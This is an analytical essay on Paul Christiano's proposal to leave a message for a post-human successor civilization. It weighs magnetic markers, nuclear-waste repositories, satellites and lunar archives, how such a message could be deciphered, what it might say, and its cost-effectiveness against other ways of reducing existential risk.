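With *a* = 1 meter and *r* = 100 meters, this is between 0.5 and 1.3 parts per million. A better material would hardly help, because the term in brackets cannot exceed 2.

The reply also understated Earth's magnetic field by a factor of 100. The field is 25 to 65 microtesla, so in a typical field of 50 microtesla the sphere adds at most 0.07 nanotesla at 100 meters. The reply gives the precision of a 1930s magnetometer as about 10 nanotesla, so a surveyor carrying one would have to pass within 20 meters of the sphere to detect it. To be noticeable from 100 meters, the sphere would need a radius of 5 to 7 meters and would weigh between 3,000 and 9,000 metric tons, which is a lot of rock to buy but a small amount for an iron mine to move.

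A permanent magnet is far easier to detect because its magnetism doesn't depend on Earth's field. A neodymium sphere of the same 1-meter radius would weigh about 31 metric tons and add roughly 870 nanotesla to the field at 100 meters. The same instrument could detect it from about 440 meters. Aircraft on mineral surveys typically fly about 200 meters up, in lines 500 to 1,000 meters apart, so a survey would have a good chance of detecting it.

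Christiano told Wiblin that magnets last longer than one might guess, but neodymium alloy corrodes quickly in damp ground, and a thin coating won't protect it for millions of years. Ferrite, the ceramic in refrigerator magnets, is a better choice because it is already an oxide and can't rust, and a ferrite sphere would be detectable from about 300 meters. It is unclear whether the sphere would stay magnetized. Some rocks have kept a weak magnetization for billions of years, but a large magnet's own field tends to demagnetize it, and the heat of deep burial could do the same.

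Detecting the magnet is also easier than realizing that somebody put it there. Kursk is full of natural magnetite, so another magnetic anomaly on a survey chart would look like more ore. The LessWrong reply raised this problem and suggested reshaping the pits and waste heaps to look unnatural on a magnetic map. This seems the best version of the idea, because the mines are among the largest things humans have made and the work would mostly involve moving material within them. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, suggests that unusual geological structures left by large mining operations could be one sign of an earlier civilization on Earth. The pits would still have to survive, and ice sheets have scraped over much of northern Europe in the past few million years alone.

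### Waste repositories and high orbits

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest leaving copies of the message in the tunnels of Onkalo, a nuclear waste repository that Finland has dug about 420 meters down in ancient granite. Using an existing repository would avoid the cost of digging. Onkalo's designers plan for 100,000 years, including the weight of another ice sheet. But over 500 million years, erosion averaging 84 centimeters per million years would remove all the rock above it.

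The waste itself might attract attention. In Gabon, uranium ore that became a natural nuclear reactor has stayed in place for about 2 billion years. Scientists recognized it in 1972 from its unusual isotopes, using methods that nobody had in 1900. Turchin also proposed laying out tunnels in a spiral, or in a pattern that would bend earthquake waves in a peculiar way. It is too late to do that at Onkalo, and the readers would again need modern instruments.

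A message on a satellite would escape geological processes. One commenter on LessWrong said that a shiny object a meter across is easy to see from the ground with telescopes or radar, even in a high orbit. Turchin replied that micrometeorites wear away about a millimeter per million years, and that to survive larger collisions too, the satellite should be a lead ball at least 4 meters wide. It would weigh 350 tons and cost $3.5 billion to launch. Another commenter cited a Falcon Heavy price of $90 million for 26 tons, which would cut the cost to about $1.2 billion, still 12 times Christiano's upper limit of $100 million. Erosion alone would remove only half a meter in 500 million years, so a 10-ton ball might be enough if nothing large hit it. But a civilization with the technology of 1900 could only look at the satellite. One commenter suggested covering it in shiny and dull facets so that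 it would twinkle out the message as it spun, provided that it was still spinning at a suitable speed.

### The Moon

Turchin and Denkenberger prefer to leave messages on the Moon because its surface changes slowly. They would bury digital records near the equator, where the ground half a meter down stays at about −20°C. They would keep human DNA in a polar crater, because biological samples need to stay below −196°C. A drawing made of craters would show where to dig.

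Micrometeorites are a minor problem for anything underground. Turchin and Denkenberger call for a meter of shielding to last 100 million years, although at the rate they cite, 1 millimeter per million years, only 10 centimeters would wear away. Larger meteorites matter more. By their figures, a 1-kilogram meteorite hits any 10-meter square about once in 25 million years and leaves a crater about a meter wide, so the square would take about 20 such hits over 500 million years. They expect a lander left on the surface to last around 10 million years, and data buried several meters down to last hundreds of millions. A Soviet probe drilled 2 meters into the Moon in the 1970s, so a shallow hole is possible. The Lunar Mission One project aimed to drill 20 to 100 meters.

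The drawing is harder, because it has to be visible from Earth.

| Crater width | What could make it | How a reader could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 meters | One-ton projectile | Spacecraft near the Moon |
| 20–40 meters | Spent rocket stage of 2–10 tons | Spacecraft near the Moon |
| 500 meters | Nuclear weapon, or a projectile of many thousand tons | One-meter telescope on Earth |

Turchin and Denkenberger think a convincing arrow would need at least ten craters. Astronomers had one-meter telescopes by about 1900, but the 500-meter figure assumes perfectly still air. On an ordinary night the atmosphere blurs anything smaller than about 2 kilometers at the Moon's distance, so the craters might have to be several times wider. Cheaper alternatives include walls of stones that cast long shadows at sunset and sheets of foil that reflect radar. The reader would probably have to reach the Moon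 to see any drawing that Christiano's budget could pay for.

The Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon in April 2019 with an Arch Mission library on board. In February 2024 the American lander Odysseus carried another to a site near the lunar south pole, where it touched down and then tipped over. Neither lander buried its archive or drew anything to mark the spot, so by Turchin and Denkenberger's estimate the archives would last about 10 million years.

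### Reading it

Wiblin's main objection was that the lizard people won't speak English and might just be confused by a buried copy of Wikipedia. Christiano replied that they would be much better off than an archaeologist with a lost language, because the message's writers would have put great effort into being understood. The writers could include a lexicon of 10,000 concepts, each with 100 pictures, 100 sentences and 100 attempts at a definition, along with every scheme for teaching a language that anyone had thought of. He thought deciphering the message would become the most important academic project in the world, because the finders would know that its writers had been more advanced than they were.

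This lexicon doesn't fit the specified 100 megabytes, because a million sentences of 100 characters each would leave no room for the definitions or the pictures. The pictures could be engraved instead. A million of them, each a millimeter square, would cover only one square meter, and the reader could look at them without having to work out a file format.

Undeciphered scripts are mostly consistent with Christiano's view. The known texts in Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, total roughly 7,400 signs, and inscriptions in the Indus script average about five signs each. His message would be more than 10,000 times as long as everything in Linear A and would include pictures. The successful decipherments are less reassuring. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952 without a bilingual text, but its language turned out to be an early form of Greek, which scholars already knew, whereas no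 successor civilization will speak a relative of English.

*A Sign in Space*, an art project by Daniela de Paulis, is a closer test because it was meant to be solved. In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent Earth a simulated alien message. Volunteers extracted the data from the radio signal in under two weeks, but it took about a year for an American father and daughter to turn the pattern of dots into diagrams of five amino acids. What the senders meant by the amino acids is still open to interpretation. The solvers had the advantages of being human, having computers and already knowing what an amino acid looks like, but the message was tiny and gave them almost no help, whereas Christiano's would repeat everything a hundred times. The exercise suggests that people can recognize a picture of a molecule without understanding why it was sent, which fits his guess that technology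 would be easier to communicate than philosophy.

Some theory also supports his view. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who were thinking about whale communication, studied when a translator can succeed without parallel texts. Most wrong translations produce nonsense, so with enough text a translator can reject them and keep the one that makes sense. They proved, for two simplified models of language, that errors become rarer as the language gets more complex and as the two sides have more in common. A huge message helps with the first condition. The second depends on how much of the world lizards and humans would describe in the same way, which the pictures are meant to increase. The theory is about how much text a translator needs, and it doesn't show that finding the right translation would be practical, especially for scholars working by hand.

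Christiano's reply is therefore fairly convincing for the payloads, but it doesn't cover the maps. He accepted that a sign, or even 10,000 words with some pictures, might be too little for a reader to decipher. He also said on LessWrong that encoding worried him more for a small map than for a large payload. Yet a finder has to understand the map first. One solution is to etch the full text and a short picture course onto every map, since the characters would fit in an area the size of a postcard. Turchin and Denkenberger quote $25,000 as the starting price of a custom Rosetta disk. At that price, $100 million would buy 4,000 disks, less than half of the 10,000 maps in Christiano's smallest plan.

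## What a message could achieve and what it would cost

Even if a successor civilization digs up a message and learns to read it, the message helps only if it leads the readers to act better than they otherwise would have. Nobody has any data on whether this would happen, because no civilization has ever received such a message.

### What to tell them

In the episode by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin thought we could make history go better if we could send as much text as we liked to people in 1600 or 1700. We could send our most important philosophy and social science, and choose which technologies to reveal. Christiano suggested a design for a really great windmill. Wiblin would leave out how to build nuclear weapons but include the game theory of deterrence and everything we know about maintaining international cooperation, so that people would be better prepared when they did build the weapons.

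Christiano also imagined that an earlier species had left a message for us. We could probably have found it at least a hundred years ago. Its writers might have had much better technology than ours, and they would have experienced the whole course of a civilization up to its extinction. At a minimum, he thought, they could have redirected our technology by showing us how to achieve some goals and not others. Advice on how to set up institutions that don't kill everyone seemed more speculative to him. In a message from us, he would also want to warn readers about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, since they probably wouldn't be thinking about it yet.

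The thought experiment makes the task look easier than it is. We know what people did after 1700, so we know which warnings they needed. The successor's history hasn't happened yet, and we can't picture the creatures who will live through it. Game theory should still apply to them, because it covers any agents whose interests conflict, but much of what we know about institutions is specific to human beings.

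The AI warning has a further weakness. The message is meant for an extinction that AI didn't cause, so its writers will have died of something else, perhaps without learning whether they were right about AI. Readers would probably learn more from an account of what killed us, but the senders have to write most of the message before it happens. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that we may not know what our worst risks are until days before the end. They suggest putting a recorder on the Moon to save perhaps 100 kilobytes of news a day to a disk. If transmissions from Earth stopped, the recorder would bury the disk in a deep hole.

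The senders also have limited space. Turchin and Denkenberger put a typical book at about a megabyte, so Christiano's message would hold a hundred books, minus the space needed for language lessons. Turchin and Denkenberger want at least 100 gigabytes, ten times the text of the English Wikipedia.

### Reviving humans or preserving knowledge

Turchin and Denkenberger need the extra space because they want the successor to recreate humans and human culture. Their message would have to persuade its readers that bringing us back is safe, that we badly want it, that they will benefit and that it is fair. But the successor could use the information and never make a human, and the senders would be extinct and unable to punish it. The senders also couldn't withhold the useful part until the readers had recreated humans, because Turchin and Denkenberger want the warnings about global risks to come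 first, so that readers can act on them immediately. The senders would therefore have to rely on the readers' gratitude and the argument about fairness.

They also concede that reviving humanity might not add much. If another civilization already exists and could colonize the galaxy, a second one is worth much less than the first, unless the message has also reduced the successor's risk of extinction. So even senders who hope for revival should probably judge their message mainly by its warnings.

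Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, wants to preserve knowledge for its own sake. His *Estate Planning for Humanity* argues that we are the only species on Earth that understands how the universe works, and that such knowledge is rare enough to be worth saving. He would keep a copy of something like Wikipedia on satellites orbiting the Sun and update it automatically, with no way to erase earlier content. Readers, perhaps 50 million years from now, would have to fetch a satellite and bring it back to Earth. That works if the aim is to preserve knowledge, but it may be too late to prevent the readers' own extinction, since humans built nuclear weapons twelve years before they launched their first satellite.

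Hawkins also claims some benefits that don't depend on anyone reading the archive. He thinks planning it would keep people aware of existential threats, encourage them to think further ahead, and give our lives a kind of purpose even if we eventually failed. This may be true, but planning to survive could bring much the same benefits.

### Whether it could do harm

The main danger of any message is that its readers develop technology faster than the wisdom to handle it. A copy of Wikipedia, for example, would include a good deal of nuclear physics and microbiology. A civilization like ours in 1900 might get a century's worth of science in a decade. If one country found the message first, it could use what it learned against the others, or they might attack it to prevent that.

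Wiblin and Christiano's answer was to choose carefully what to send, but leaving out instructions for building dangerous technology isn't enough. The game theory of deterrence makes little sense to readers who don't know that a weapon can destroy a whole country, and once they know, some of them will try to build one. A warning about AI could also lead readers to try to build it, and Miller's proposed broadcast to other planets had the same problem. Even an explanation of solar panels would involve the physics of semiconductors, which computers also depend on.

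A second answer is that speed alone may not matter much. Christiano told Wiblin that speeding up all AI research, including safety work, would mainly make everything happen sooner. To improve the outcome, people have to make safety advance faster than the rest. He was talking about our own AI research, but the argument also applies to a message. It would help most by changing the order of discovery, so that its readers understood deterrence, biosafety and alignment before they needed them.

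However, Christiano also expected technology to be easier to communicate than philosophy. Readers might understand the drawings of machines decades before they understood the chapters on how to govern them, so the message could help them build the machines too early. The senders could leave out the engineering, but they would then lose the effect on technology, which was the one Christiano was most confident about.

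Readers might also not trust the message. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* advises civilizations to normally avoid alien signals, with an exception for a civilization that already expects to build a hostile AI and has little to lose by listening. Text etched in stone is safer than a signal that might contain a program, but readers could still reasonably hesitate to take survival advice from a species that died out. Their caution would limit both the harm and the good a message could do.

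Suppose a message has a two-in-three chance of raising the successor's odds of survival by one percentage point and a one-in-three chance of lowering them by the same amount. The expected gain is only a third of a percentage point. If harm and benefit are equally likely, the expected gain is zero. The senders would be extinct, so they could not correct a harmful message.

### What a successor's survival is worth

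Christiano was willing to help the lizards even though he expected them to want very different things from us. Wiblin wasn't sure that they would be any worse than us. Humans are only one of the civilizations that evolution could have produced, and we have no others to compare ourselves with. Christiano said that one of the most important open questions in philosophy is which other value systems we should be happy to see replace our own.

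He also asked himself whether we should risk extinction to let the lizards take over, and said he was more inclined to let them take over than to run a significant risk of extinction. His answer is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means he would accept the lizards as our replacements if the alternative was a serious chance that nobody survived. But he may have meant that he would gladly help them but wouldn't endanger humanity for their sake. Leaving a message doesn't require that choice, because the message takes effect only after we are gone.

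A successor might share some of our values, because animals that can't cooperate are unlikely to build a technological civilization, and cooperation probably favors some sense of fairness. It is less certain that a successor would care about others. Most lizards abandon their eggs, for example, although their descendants could evolve into devoted parents over a few hundred million years. If the successor were cruel on a large scale, helping it survive would make the future worse.

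In *Futures sustainability*, the futures researcher Bruce Tonn (2007) considers whether life on Earth would be better off if humans died out. He uses three probabilities: that humans avoid extinction and settle beyond the solar system before the Sun destroys Earth, that intelligent life re-evolves if we don't survive, and that the new species succeeds. Human extinction is the better option only if the product of the second and third exceeds the first. Tonn saw no good reason to think a new species would have a much higher chance than ours, because it might equally be better or worse than us. If the chances are the same, humans are the better bet, because re-evolution is never certain.

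By the same comparison, a message can recover only a little of what extinction would lose. Suppose humans and their successors would each have a 50% chance of success, and the chance of re-evolution is 40%. Our extinction would cut life's overall chance of success from 50% to 20%. If every successor found and understood a message that raised its chance of success by one percentage point, the overall chance would rise to 20.4%.

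### Where 1/300 might come from

The share of the loss that a message recovers, *G*, is the product of four factors:

*G* = *A* × *F* × *d* × *v*

Here *A* is the chance that a successor arises, *F* the chance that it finds and understands the message, *d* the rise in its chance of success, and *v* the value of its success relative to ours. For simplicity, the formula measures the loss against a human future that would certainly have gone well.

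Wiblin remembered the original post as saying that the project could improve the successor's odds by one percentage point. One percent times one third is 1/300, so Christiano may have put the other three factors together at about a third, though he could have reached his figure in some other way.

A third seems too high. At Christiano's later target of a 25% chance of discovery, *G* could be no more than 1/400 for a one-point rise, even if a successor were certain to arise, understood the whole message and mattered as much as we do. He also described 1/300 as what a message might achieve if all went well. More cautious guesses might be a 20% chance of a successor, a 10% chance that it finds and understands the message, a rise of one point, and half the value of our own success. These give a *G* of 1/10,000. A message that changed history as much as Christiano hoped might raise the odds by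 ten points instead of one, which would make *G* ten times larger.

The estimated cost has also risen. Wiblin thought $10 million was incredibly low, and Christiano, who had talked to people about storage and how anyone would find the message, agreed that $100 million was more realistic. He expected most of the money to go on the landmark, with millions left to pay a few people to work on the content for years. Wiblin thought the content would be the hardest part. Christiano guessed that a few person-years might be enough for it, but that looks optimistic for his lexicon of a million pictures. An illustrator who drew ten a day would need about 400 working years. Photographs and AI-generated images would be much quicker, but somebody would still have to check that each one's meaning was clear.

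If the chance of non-AI extinction is 1 in 1,000, a message that recovers 1/300 of the loss is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 300,000. A $10 million message would therefore cost $30 billion per percentage point of equivalent risk reduction, and a $100 million message would cost $300 billion.

| Chance of non-AI extinction | Share recovered | Price per point at $10 million | Price per point at $100 million |
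|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/300 | $300 billion | $3 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/300 | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| 3 in 100 | 1/300 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/10,000 | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 3 in 100 | 1/10,000 | $33 billion | $333 billion |

The two higher risks match estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics over the next century. His figures are for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse with survivors, so the chance of extinction should be lower. Tonn doubted that nuclear war could kill everyone and thought extinction would probably require an unlikely sequence of disasters.

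### Other ways to spend the money

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which includes Ord's figures, Shulman and Thornley propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect these measures to cut the risk of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade, and think 0.5 is a better estimate. That works out at $4 trillion per percentage point, or $800 billion using the 0.5 estimate. Since most such catastrophes would probably leave survivors, reducing the risk of extinction by one point would cost more.

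On Christiano's numbers, the message looks cheaper, even at $100 million. But Shulman and Thornley can justify their spending by the lives it would save in this generation alone. Even a 0.1-point cut would save at least 181,500 American lives on average, which they value at $646 billion or more after discounting. Any reduction in extinction risk would be an additional benefit. A message would save nobody now alive. Most of their budget would go to large programs, such as monitoring the country's wastewater for new pathogens, and a donor with $100 million could look for something cheaper.

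One candidate is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Ord recommends raising its budget to $80 million a year, so $100 million would fund it for 15 months, or one-eightieth of a century. If the non-AI extinction risk is spread evenly over the century, the funding would have to prevent about 27% of that risk during those 15 months to match a message that recovers 1/300 of the loss, which is a lot to expect of a treaty office. If the message recovers only 1/10,000, the funding would have to prevent just 0.8%, which seems much more achievable. The overall level of non-AI risk cancels out of this comparison, so the result depends mostly on how much of the loss a message would recover.

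How a message compares with work on AI depends on the risk of extinction from other causes. Christiano told Wiblin there was roughly a 10% chance that we would get AI alignment wrong and lose most of the value of the future. By his estimate, the message would be worth as much as removing 1/300 of the non-AI extinction risk. If that risk is 1 in 1,000, spending $100 million on AI safety would match the message by removing 1/30,000 of the AI risk. If it is 3%, the spending would have to remove 1/1,000 of the AI risk. Christiano said that any way of addressing AI risk would probably be better than the message, although he was partly thinking of where his own skills lay.

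Turchin and Denkenberger don't claim that their archive is more cost-effective than other ways of reducing existential risk. Their cheapest option, putting less than a kilogram of data on someone else's Moon lander, would cost about $1 million, but they say a single such message would have only a minuscule chance of bringing humans back. They hope some of the money might come from space tourists, or from people who want their own data or remains preserved. Such donors might not otherwise pay to prevent extinction, so the project would take less money away from better uses. Lunar Mission One, which planned to charge people for storing their data on the Moon, had trouble raising enough money.

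Christiano's six-month study might cost $100,000 for one researcher's time, a thousandth of the larger budget. Starting with the landmark is sensible because geologists and engineers could rule out bad designs fairly quickly. A message's effect on its readers is harder to study, though historians could at least consider in detail what a message to people in 1700 or 1900 would have changed.

Pedicini, Sivitilli and Pykälä planned the project closest to this study, a review paper and a game about leaving human knowledge for future or alien minds. They wanted to examine the motives, the engineering and especially who gets to contribute to the message. The game would let children and other non-specialists try drafting a message, and the project would collect their responses. Their outline doesn't mention cost-effectiveness.
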